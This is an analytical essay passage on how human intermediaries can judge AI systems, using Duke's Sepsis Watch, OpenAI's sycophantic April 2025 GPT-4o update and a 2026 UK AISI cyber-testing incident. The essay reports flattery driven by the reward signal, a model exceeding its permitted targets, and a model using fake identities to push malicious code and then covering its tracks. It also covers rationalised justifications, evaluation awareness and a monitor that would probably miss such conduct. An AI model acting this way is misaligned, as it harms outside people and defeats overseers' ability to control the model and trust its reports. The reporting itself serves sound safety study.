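The developers trained the model on about 42,000 hospital stays at Duke. Its inputs included details that stay the same during a visit, such as age and earlier illnesses, and ones that change, such as blood pressure, laboratory results and medication. Every hour the model produced a score between 0 and 1 for a patient's risk of meeting the hospital's sepsis criteria within four hours.

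An app showed each patient as a coloured card. Yellow meant low risk, orange medium risk, and red high risk, which was a score above 60%. Black marked patients who already met the criteria for sepsis, whom a separate set of fixed rules identified every five minutes. On an average day, about 14 patients met the criteria and seven were at high risk (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020, *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*). So rules that a doctor could read identified about two-thirds of the patients the nurses had to call about, and the opaque model identified the rest.

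Most red cards were false alarms. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019), written by members of the team that built the system, reports that only 20% of alerts at the red threshold were correct. A nurse who read a score of 60% as a 60% chance of sepsis would therefore have overstated the risk threefold. The model still ranked patients well. In a test on emergency visits from 2018, it would have scored a patient who developed sepsis above one who did not about 94% of the time. But most alerts can be wrong because most patients don't have sepsis, just as most of a good dog's alerts at a checkpoint can be wrong when there is rarely anything to find.

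The model was a recurrent neural network, which processes measurements in sequence, and its users could not reliably tell how its inputs led to a score. The developers did not try to explain its outputs. Clinical leaders cared more about accuracy than explanations, partly because doctors treat sepsis in much the same way whatever its cause. Experts also often disagree about whether a patient has sepsis, so it was unclear what a correct explanation would look like.

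The developers included some of doctors' own actions as inputs, such as giving antibiotics or ordering a test, because they improved the predictions. But one emergency doctor complained that a call came an hour after every order for blood cultures. In such cases the prediction partly reflected the doctor's own suspicion, as a dog's alert may reflect its handler's, and the doctor learned little from the call.

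### Why the hospital put nurses in between

An earlier warning system had sent pop-ups straight to staff, more than 100 a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. The Sepsis Watch team wanted a person to screen the alerts first, and chose the rapid response nurses, who help with deteriorating patients throughout the hospital. One nurse per 12-hour shift carried the tablet, alongside other duties. The team set the model's threshold partly to suit this nurse, and agreed on a maximum of about four red alerts an hour.

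The nurse could not diagnose sepsis or order treatment. Those decisions stayed with the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient.

Suppose a man arrives with a cough and his card turns red. The nurse, who is elsewhere in the hospital, opens his electronic chart and reads his history, test results and the emergency staff's notes. The nurse calls the attending physician, says that the man has come up as high risk and has already had a lactate test, and asks whether the physician is considering sepsis. If the physician rules it out, the nurse moves the card to a list of screened patients. If the physician is unsure, the man goes on a monitoring list.

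If the doctor agrees, the nurse moves the card to the treatment list. A federal standard called SEP-1 sets out tests and treatments that a septic patient should receive, some within three hours and others within six. Duke's doctors had often started these but not finished them. The nurse tracks each item on the tablet and calls the bedside nurse if a doctor has ordered antibiotics that nobody has given.

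### How the nurses earned a hearing

Madeleine Clare Elish, who described the moral crumple zone, studied the project at the developers' invitation. In 2020 she and Watkins argued in *Repairing Innovation* that a new AI system breaks existing working relationships, which someone has to repair before the system is useful. At Duke, the rapid response nurses did most of this repair work.

The system mainly disrupted the hospital hierarchy, because nurses were now calling senior doctors they had hardly met about patients the nurses had not seen. In *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* (Hao, 2023; first published in 2020), one nurse recalled thinking, "Are you kidding me?" Head nurses held pizza parties to win over their colleagues.

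The doctors were harder to win over. For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors a few months after the launch. Some doctors had asked the nurses whether the calls could expose them to a malpractice suit. One doctor told Sandhu that "every single call we get is completely disruptive to workflow." The nurses learned to avoid shift changes, to discuss several patients in one call, and to ask how the doctor was before mentioning sepsis. They were careful not to argue, and one nurse explained that the doctor knew the patient, while she was only looking at a screen.

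They also started reading the chart before every call, which the designers had not planned. Doctors wanted to know why the system had flagged a patient, and Dina Sarro, who helped to lead the nurses, told WIRED in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that she had no good answer. The chart gave her something to tell them, but the reasons for concern that a nurse found there may have had nothing to do with the model's score. Elish found that staff also made up explanations of how the model worked. One nurse wrongly thought it searched the records for keywords.

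Tact and preparation took time. If reading a chart and making a call took ten minutes, 21 patients a day would take three and a half hours, on top of the nurse's other work. Elish and Watkins argue that hospitals undervalue such work because people give the credit for AI to its designers. Some nurses enjoyed the role, and one preferred it to lifting and cleaning patients. An army that appoints liaisons should still allow for these hours from the start, or the liaisons will have to take them from something else.

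The nurses' caution also delayed some warnings. They often waited for more information to appear in the chart before they were confident enough to call, and could then wait another hour or two for a busy doctor. A two-hour wait uses up half of a four-hour warning. Waiting for more information probably delayed the most valuable alerts most, because a model is most useful when it detects something that nobody can yet see in the chart.

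### Building trust without explanations

Sendak and colleagues argue that doctors did not need to know how the model reached each score. Doctors rely on blood tests without knowing exactly how the laboratory produces the results, because regulators check the laboratories and doctors know how often the tests are wrong. No comparable regulation existed for the model, so the team had to supply its own evidence.

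Before the launch, the model ran for three months without affecting anyone's care. Senior clinicians reviewed 50 high-risk cases, with a 72-hour delay, to check the threshold. The team compared the model with other methods on Duke's own patients and presented the model's successes and failures at staff meetings. The team also registered a clinical trial, discussed switching the system off if care did not improve, and appointed an outside board to monitor safety. It wrote a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, laid out like a drug label. The sheet warned staff not to use the model in intensive care without further evaluation and to stop using it if its performance declined.

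These methods gave staff some reason to think that the model worked, or a way to find out if it did not. The team's other methods would have raised trust in a bad model just as well. Clinicians already known to their colleagues promoted Sepsis Watch as a home-grown solution, while the statisticians largely kept away from front-line staff in the last four weeks. The team called it a "tool" and never used the term "artificial intelligence", which may have avoided some of the distrust that Schilke and Reimann found when people disclose that they use AI. Staff did hear about the model's performance, so this was not quite concealment. But a liaison who chose words this carefully with soldiers could seem evasive if the soldiers found out.

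Sendak and colleagues also noted that staff may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot and adjusted with experience. The researchers were judging their own project, but doctors readily listed the model's mistakes in Sandhu's interviews, which suggests that at least the doctors did not trust it blindly.

### Effects on treatment and on deaths

In the six months from March 2018, before Sepsis Watch launched, 1,377 adults developed sepsis in Duke's emergency department. About 51% of them received antibiotics, a lactate test and blood cultures within three hours, and 8.9% died in hospital. Sendak and colleagues gave these figures as a baseline for the trial. The trial enrolled 32,003 people and ended in July 2019, according to BiotechHunter's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*.

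Later figures come from organisations with an interest in the result. Duke's own innovation institute, which built the system, reports that the hospital doubled its compliance with the three-hour part of SEP-1. HIMSS's *Squeaky Clean Data Strategy That Prevents Sepsis* (2023), a promotional case study by a health technology organisation that had advised Duke, gives more detail:

| Measure | Before | After |
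|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 compliance, Duke University Hospital | 31% | 68% |
| SEP-1 compliance, Duke Regional Hospital | 49% | 73% |
| Deaths from sepsis, all three Duke hospitals | 8% | 5.5% |

(The 31% is lower than the 51% in the baseline because SEP-1 includes more than those three steps.)

The large improvement in treatment is what one would expect when a nurse follows up every item. The fall in deaths is much weaker evidence, because the study had no comparison group and a hospital that looks harder for sepsis may find milder cases. If eight of 100 septic patients die, and the hospital then identifies 45 more who would have survived anyway, the death rate falls from 8% to 5.5% without any lives being saved.

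Better compliance doesn't necessarily save lives either. When 11 hospitals in Pittsburgh's university system introduced SEP-1, doctors ordered more tests and gave more antibiotics and fluids, but deaths did not fall significantly, according to Physician's Weekly. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports more encouraging results for a different model. In two emergency departments, compliance rose by 5.0 percentage points and deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 points. Patients received antibiotics sooner when nurses reported telling the doctor about the concern. That study also compared periods before and after the launch, so other changes at the hospitals could explain part of the result.

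Even if Sepsis Watch saved lives, the model's predictions may not have been the reason. Elish and Watkins wondered whether the nurses' calls had helped just by keeping sepsis in doctors' minds, according to Royer's (2020) summary of *Repairing Innovation*. One doctor told Sandhu about becoming more vigilant and always half expecting the phone to ring. A hospital could test this by having nurses make the same number of calls about patients chosen by a simple score, and if patients did equally well, the hospital would need the nurses more than the neural network.

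Duke extended Sepsis Watch to the emergency departments of its two community hospitals in June 2019. In 2023, HIMSS still described the rapid response nurses as the people who received its alerts. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on patients at Summa Health, a different hospital group. In May 2025, Duke launched a separate model that predicts when patients on its wards will deteriorate, and in April 2026 it was expanding it through the health system, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation.

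### What the doctors came to trust

The nurses trusted the model more than the doctors did, perhaps partly because they saw different patients. One nurse was impressed that patients Sepsis Watch had flagged later arrived in her cardiac intensive care unit. Flagged patients who turned out to be fine never went there, so she saw the model's successes more often than its false alarms. The emergency doctors saw the false alarms, and one remembered at least two patients who had gone to intensive care without any call. The nurses also received regular data on the programme's results, while several doctors were still asking for feedback.

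So the nurses' confidence in the system did not simply pass to the doctors, which fits the models of trust transfer, since the doctors barely knew the nurses. The nurses did get the doctors' attention, though. Doctors said they often ignored pop-ups but responded to a person on the phone. Even when they did not trust an alert, some relied on the call enough to watch the patient more closely or order tests sooner.

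A call also combined the model's alert with the nurse's reading of the chart, so a doctor who found the calls useful might have been trusting only the nurse's clinical judgement. The alert was based on the same record the nurse had read, so agreement between the two was not independent evidence. A nurse could have separated them by telling the doctor, for example, that the system had flagged a patient but that nothing in the chart looked worrying. The doctor could then have learned how often such alerts were right.

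### The nurse and the dog handler

A dog handler usually cannot check an alert without bringing in people to search. The nurse could compare every alert with the chart within minutes, and the doctor could examine the patient. This makes a liaison's job much easier, because a false alarm wastes a phone call and staff usually notice the mistake quickly. Missed cases are harder to catch, because nurses called about red and black cards and emergency staff had to notice any patient the model wrongly scored as low risk.

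The nurses knew the model less well than a handler knows a dog. Two nurses had helped to design the system, but most first used it in a training session, where they practised on an app with invented patients. They knew a great deal about sepsis but little about how the model failed. They saw only a card change colour, while a handler can also read small changes in a dog's behaviour before it sits to signal a find.

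The developers and senior clinicians had tested the model, and the attending physician decided on treatment. The nurses did not certify the model or promise that it was right. This was fair to them because they had no control over its accuracy, but they still had to defend its alerts to irritated doctors.

The hospital did not certify nurse and model as a pair either, and the published accounts of the training mention no test of whether a nurse could tell a good alert from a bad one. The hospital could easily have given each nurse a blind test on a sample of alerts from the three silent months before the nurse's first call. At seven red cards a day, those months would have produced about 600 alerts, and the hospital's records would have shown which of those patients later developed sepsis.

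## The 2025 GPT-4o update and systems that change after testing

A liaison's test results apply only to the version of the system they tested. A company that runs an AI system over the internet can replace that version at any time, and it can misjudge the replacement. OpenAI did both in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, then the default language model in its chatbot, ChatGPT.

The update made the model too flattering and agreeable, a fault researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation.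 About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

### How the model learned to flatter

In one part of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI rates them on several measures called reward signals, and the training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on how much each signal counts.

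The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

A small change in weighting can change which answer scores higher. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. The main signal scores a candid answer at 0.9 and a flattering one at 0.5, while the users' signal scores them at 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 60% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.66. If it counts for 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65.

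### A warning that lost to the scores

OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it. Automated tests of skills such as maths, coding and conversation generally looked good. In a trial with a small share of users, people preferred the new version and were more likely to come back to it daily. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, and some said it felt slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's guidelines discouraged it and its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

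OpenAI relied on the scores and finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the model too eager to validate people and had set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI overruled a specific finding as well as a general sense that something was wrong. Either way, its decision resembles that of a commander who hears from a handler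 that a dog isn't itself today but deploys it anyway because it passed its test.

The user trial was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because it partly measured how often people pressed thumbs-up. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups tends to do well in such a trial whether or not it has improved. Similarly, a dog team that has learned to pick up cues from evaluators can pass a test that isn't double-blind.

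OpenAI then changed its release rules. Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release, even if the scores look good and the only evidence is testers' judgement. The company also added tests for sycophancy, planned an early trial for volunteers, and promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

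### Why unease alone would be a poor rule

A tester's unease alone is not enough reason for OpenAI to cancel an update. Suppose that one update in ten is harmful, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of harmful updates and 30% of harmless ones. Out of 100 updates, they will feel uneasy about eight harmful ones and 27 harmless ones, so only 23% of the updates that make them uneasy will be harmful.

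People can also dislike a change that makes a system safer. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the campaign group Common Sense Media found it better at detecting mental health problems. But some users called it cold and felt they had lost a friend. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) analysed 668,000 Reddit posts and found that the share of negative posts about OpenAI's models rose by 10.3 percentage points around the release. Reddit users aren't typical of the public, but a company that acted only on their complaints might have withdrawn the safer model.

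Impressions also depend on what people expect. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each worked with one of six language models after reading a description that was accurate, too flattering or too modest. Those who read a description that was too flattering rated the model more highly before using it, and the gap had not fully closed after three tasks. The quality of participants' work depended on which model they used. Their impressions changed depending on whether the model met their expectations and how confident they felt, with no clear relation to how well they did the tasks. Expert testers have far more experience than these participants, but a tester who has heard that an update is excellent might still be disappointed if it is only decent.

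Testers' unease is a good reason to pause and investigate. A 23% chance of harm is more than twice the 10% chance before the testers spoke, and a week's delay does little harm compared with a mistake that reaches 500 million people. OpenAI could have asked its testers for examples and then measured how often the new model praised bad ideas compared with the old one. Testers should also write down their impressions before they see the scores, so that the company can learn over time whose unease is worth acting on. That learning would take a while, because OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year.

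### How a better system can make a worse team

An update can cause trouble for a liaison even when it improves the system. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it with elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and still trusts the system with those patients.

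Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with a game in which online workers decided whether objects such as blue squares were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Workers earned four cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. They could also pay to have the answer computed, which left them with nothing for that object. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worker who always accepted its advice would break even on average. To make money, workers had to learn which kinds of object Marvin got wrong.

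After 75 of the 150 rounds, some workers received a version of Marvin that was right 85% of the time. Their teams did better than teams that kept the less accurate version if the new one made no new kinds of mistake, but worse if it did.

The payments show how this can happen. A worker who knows all of the old Marvin's weak spots accepts its advice on 80 of 100 objects and earns $3.20. Suppose the new Marvin handles all the old weak spots correctly but fails on 15 other objects. A worker who sticks to the old rule now accepts 65 correct answers and 15 wrong ones, and earns $0.20. A newcomer who accepted everything would earn $1.00, so experienced workers do worse than newcomers until they notice the change.

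Bansal and colleagues measure this kind of disruption with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

They retrained small prediction models on more data and found scores between 40% and 76%, although every new model was better overall. Those models were far simpler than today's systems, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The remedy Bansal and colleagues proposed was to add a penalty for new mistakes during training:

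total penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × penalty for mistakes the old version did not make

The developer chooses λ. A higher value preserves more of what users have learned, and at first it costs little accuracy.

Some complaints about GPT-5 fit this pattern. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes users who found that their usual ways of phrasing requests no longer worked as well. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found reports of broken writing and coding routines, but they also found that negative posts about Anthropic's models fell by 10.5 points around the release of Claude 4. People don't object to every update, though their approval doesn't prove that they know where the new version fails.

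### Recognising a bad update

People tend to assume that an update is an improvement. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied 280 people who corrected a software agent as it moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. After each round of corrections the agent changed, and most participants could choose between the old and new versions. The researchers had warned them that a change could make the agent worse.

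Some participants watched both versions on the grid where they had just made their corrections. They chose correctly only 42.0% of the time when the new version was worse overall. Others watched both versions on the grid where their scores differed most, and chose correctly 72.7% of the time. A liaison who tries an updated drone over the usual training ground may learn less than one who watches it where the versions differ most. A developer can find such cases by running both versions on thousands of stored cases and selecting those where the outputs differ.

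A liaison who asks a language model a few familiar questions may generalise wrongly from the answers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 kinds of task. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The revisions were fairly predictable, and some of the inferences behind them would be reasonable about a person. For example, someone who can work out a figure in economics can usually do arithmetic. But the model Llama-2 70B got such an economics question right and then failed at basic arithmetic. It also tracked players swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed on another with almost the same wording.

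Vafa and colleagues used these judgements to estimate how well people's expectations would match eight models' real answers. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, matched best when people were willing to rely on a model they thought more likely right than wrong. It matched worst when they required 99% confidence, though the scores were very close, with GPT-4 at 0.379 and the best model at 0.392. The models are now outdated, and participants saw only one answer at a time, whereas a liaison has months of experience. But after an update, the liaison doesn't know how much of that experience still applies, and a few good answers are poor evidence that all of it does.

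### Dogs change too, but handlers can watch it happen

Dogs also change after their tests, so dog teams have to retrain and recertify. The need to retest AI systems therefore doesn't weaken the comparison with dogs.

But a dog usually changes over weeks, in front of a handler who works with it daily, and its bad habits affect only that dog. OpenAI's update reached all of ChatGPT within two days, an example of Wood's point that one fault can affect every copy at once. One advantage of AI systems is that a company can restore an earlier version, which a handler can't do with a dog. But the version OpenAI restored was also too flattering, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

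An AI system can also change without its users knowing. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models in *Silent Updates*. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. A handler would notice if the kennel swapped the dog every two months and kept the name, but a liaison might see no difference on the screen when a model is swapped. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to check that the model they were using was the one in the published safety tests.

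Testing one version of a product may not reveal a change in another. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that in October 2025 the website version of xAI's Grok 4 model scored a piece of pseudo-science anywhere from 10 to 92. Two weeks later its scores were between 70 and 75, with no documented change of version. The developer version's average score stayed the same, so a liaison who tested only that version would have missed the change.

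An army is in a stronger position than an ordinary customer because it can run a system on its own computers or refuse a contract that allows changes without notice.

### What recertification would have to track

The record should first state exactly what the liaison tested. The model's name isn't enough, because a new system prompt, filter or search tool can change how the system behaves while the model stays the same. OpenAI's Sunday-night repair was a change of this kind. The hosting company Replicate identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents, so a user can check that nothing has changed. A certificate for a liaison and a system could include such a code and lapse when the code changes.

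Not every change deserves a full retest, however. The Pentagon's rule that "substantially" different algorithms need new approval gives no measure of the difference. Abraham and Bucknall find similar vagueness in civilian rules and propose three triggers, which an army could adapt:

| What changes | What Abraham and Bucknall propose | What a liaison would also need |
|---|---|---|
| The system's abilities, or which requests it refuses | Full re-evaluation | A new blind test and a new briefing for the unit |
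| Its answers to a fixed set of prompts | Updated documentation | The cases where old and new answers differ most |
| A component, such as a system prompt or filter | A disclosure within a set time | Notice beforehand and a short retest |

The retest should count new mistakes separately, because total accuracy can hide them. Suppose the doctor's two systems each assess the same 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are elderly. The old system gets 950 right, including all the elderly patients, and the new one gets 980 right but makes all 20 of its mistakes on the elderly. The compatibility score is high, at 930/950, or 98%, but the error rate for elderly patients has risen from zero to 20%. A liaison should therefore check each situation in which the unit has been relying on the system. To be reasonably sure that the rate of new mistakes in one situation is below 1%, the liaison would need 368 cases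 with no new mistakes (using the exact 95% interval), which a computer can run overnight.

Updating the liaison's own knowledge takes longer. The Air Force gives a new dog and handler up to 90 days to meet its detection standards, while OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o averaged about ten weeks apart. At that pace, a liaison who needed the full 90 days with each version would never qualify. An army would have to keep each version in service for much longer than 90 days and let the liaison practise with the next one before the unit switches to it.

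Keeping an old version also means keeping its faults, including security holes that an enemy may discover. If a repair can't wait, the unit could install it at once and, until the liaison finishes the retest, use the system only where someone can check its output.

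## A 2026 security test and systems that pursue complex goals

A liaison can test the right version of a system and still be wrong about what it will do. This happened in July 2026 to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities. Its staff probably know such models as well as anyone outside the companies that build them, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 surprised them.

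### What happened in the test

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs that tested how well seven models could attack computer networks. AISI asked each model to obtain a protected piece of data in a simulated network and let it work alone over many steps. It gave the models internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the most they could do. It did not tell them to avoid deceiving people, since earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction.

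AISI counted 19 actions against real people or organisations across ten of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated public software project, then used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone objected in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic called the model's behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

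The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour.

The set-up was partly to blame, because faulty instructions in some runs put the intended route to the data off limits. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of its ten such runs, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in runs where the model had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly.

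Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 exceeded its task in nine of 43 runs. The attack on the software project occurred in only one of those nine. A liaison who watched ten of the 43 runs at random would have had a 77% chance of missing it.

### Asking a model about its values

Roff and Danks wanted soldiers to understand an autonomous weapon's values. The obvious way to learn a language model's values is to ask it, and AISI's researchers tested how well its answers predict what it does.

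Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation with no connection to the internet. When a model works on a long task, it periodically condenses its progress into a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications. Some stated that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets and that the attack would affect real people. With each edited summary, the researchers let the model continue its task and separately asked it whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

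With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of bounds, but it continued the attack just as often as before. With all 16 clarifications, it continued in all 25 replays, so a liaison who interviewed the model and predicted from its answers that it would stop would have been wrong every time.

An explicit order stopped the model much more often than information alone. When the summary also contained a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 replays (12%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 31%). Few commanders would accept even that rate of disobedience from a soldier, though Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a model would normally receive such an order in its main instructions, where it might have more effect.

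Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they had said that doing so would harm real people. The gap between what the models said and what they did varied with the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, all from Anthropic. So a liaison who relies on interviews can get a different impression by changing a few words.

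People also fail to live up to what they say, and soldiers learn to judge a comrade by what he does under pressure. A liaison should judge a model the same way.

### How the model justified itself

Mythos 5 often claimed that the maintainer was a character invented for the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 reasons that models gave for this claim but that did not support it. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 12%, it cited the year 2026 as a sign that the date was fake, although the year was in fact 2026.

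Every invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. Less capable models from the same company gave fewer invalid reasons, so lack of ability does not explain the pattern. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to finish its task. They acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, since they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

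The answers also got worse over time. The researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every step of the 25 replays with all the clarifications, and it answered more often that the maintainer was simulated as the attack went on. It had found nothing to support this. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen along the way and judged that the new evidence pointed against a connection between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 replays, and for a connection in one. A liaison who checked in regularly would have heard increasingly confident reassurance as the attack progressed.

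Automated supervision has the same weakness. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic examined a separate incident involving one of its models and concluded that its monitoring program would probably have missed it, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Whoever monitors such a system should check its actions against a list of what it is allowed to do, and give little weight to its reasons.

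### Better behaviour in newer models

To find out how common this conduct is, AISI built 100 fictional hacking challenges in which another language model simulates the computers and websites. Each challenge specifies a permitted target and begins after several failed attempts. The table shows how often each model went as far as trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
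|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

The two zeros have different explanations. In its reasoning, GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles as its reason for not attacking, so it might attack if the obstacles were smaller. OpenAI's later models attacked more often, which fits this explanation. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds, which is more reassuring, but it also often suspected that the challenge was testing its conduct.

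Anthropic and AISI interpret the improvement in Anthropic's newer models differently. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models were careful because they recognised a test. Both explanations may be right, and AISI's data can't separate them because the models that behaved better also suspected a test more often.

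Recognising a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. It may have treated the outsiders as fictional because it had worked out that they were, and it might be more careful with real people. This doesn't excuse Mythos 5's actions in the July incident, because its target was real.

### Measuring whether a model knows it is being tested

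Evaluation awareness is researchers' term for a model's recognition that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Later that year, Anthropic found that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better than earlier models at noticing tests, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*.

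The 2026 figures come from models carrying out tasks. AISI read the models' written reasoning and asked them afterwards what the exercise had been for. Anthropic also examines activity inside the model, which can reveal a suspicion that the model never writes down. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's findings, gives the result for Claude Mythos Preview. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), gives the figures for Anthropic's later models.

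| What researchers measured | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Telling records of tests from ordinary use | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.83 (people: 0.92) |
| Internal signs of suspecting a test | Claude Mythos Preview | about 29% of records |
| Internal signs that awareness of a test shaped a choice | Claude Opus 5 | 32% of records |
| The same | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| The same | Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
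| The same | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Raising the possibility of an alignment test in written reasoning | Claude Mythos 5 | 2% of AISI's runs |
| Identifying an alignment test when asked afterwards | Claude Mythos 5 | 45% of AISI's runs |

(An alignment test checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, as opposed to how capable it is.)

The methods differ too much to show a single trend from 2025 to 2026, though the four figures that rise from 32% to 43% are comparable. The two results for Mythos 5 show how much the findings depend on the method. A liaison who only read the model's reasoning would conclude that it almost never suspected a test. Asking the model afterwards whether it suspected one could exaggerate its awareness, since the question may suggest the answer.

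As cheema objects, Anthropic reports how often awareness influenced a choice but says little about how, or how much, it changed the model's behaviour. That is what a liaison would most need to know. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 5% of jobs when it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will break the rules in 0.5% of them. If it suspects a test in only 1% of real jobs, it will break the rules in about 5% of those jobs, ten times the rate the liaison measured. The 1% figure is plausible because OpenAI has found its models reasoning that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, according to Järviniemi and colleagues.

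Double-blind tests don't solve this problem, because the examiner must hide the existence of the test from the system. Examiners can partly address it by replaying ordinary jobs from the unit's own records, which contain fewer signs of a test than invented scenarios do. They can also run the same scenario with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the results. If the system behaves equally well in both, its good behaviour is more likely to carry over to real work.

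### Dogs that pass for the wrong reason

Dogs also pass tests in ways nobody intended. Some dogs trained to recognise a disease by smell learned to respond to how people had handled the urine samples. Suppose a hospital freezes its patients' samples while healthy volunteers bring in fresh ones. A dog that can smell the effects of freezing will get every sample right without knowing anything about the disease. Even a double-blind test will not expose this, because it only prevents people in the room from cueing the dog, and the clue is in the sample.

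This failure is serious because a doctor who relied on such a dog could send sick people home. It also weakens any claim that a handler always knows what a dog has learned, since a handler who sees a dog respond confidently and correctly has no reason to doubt it.

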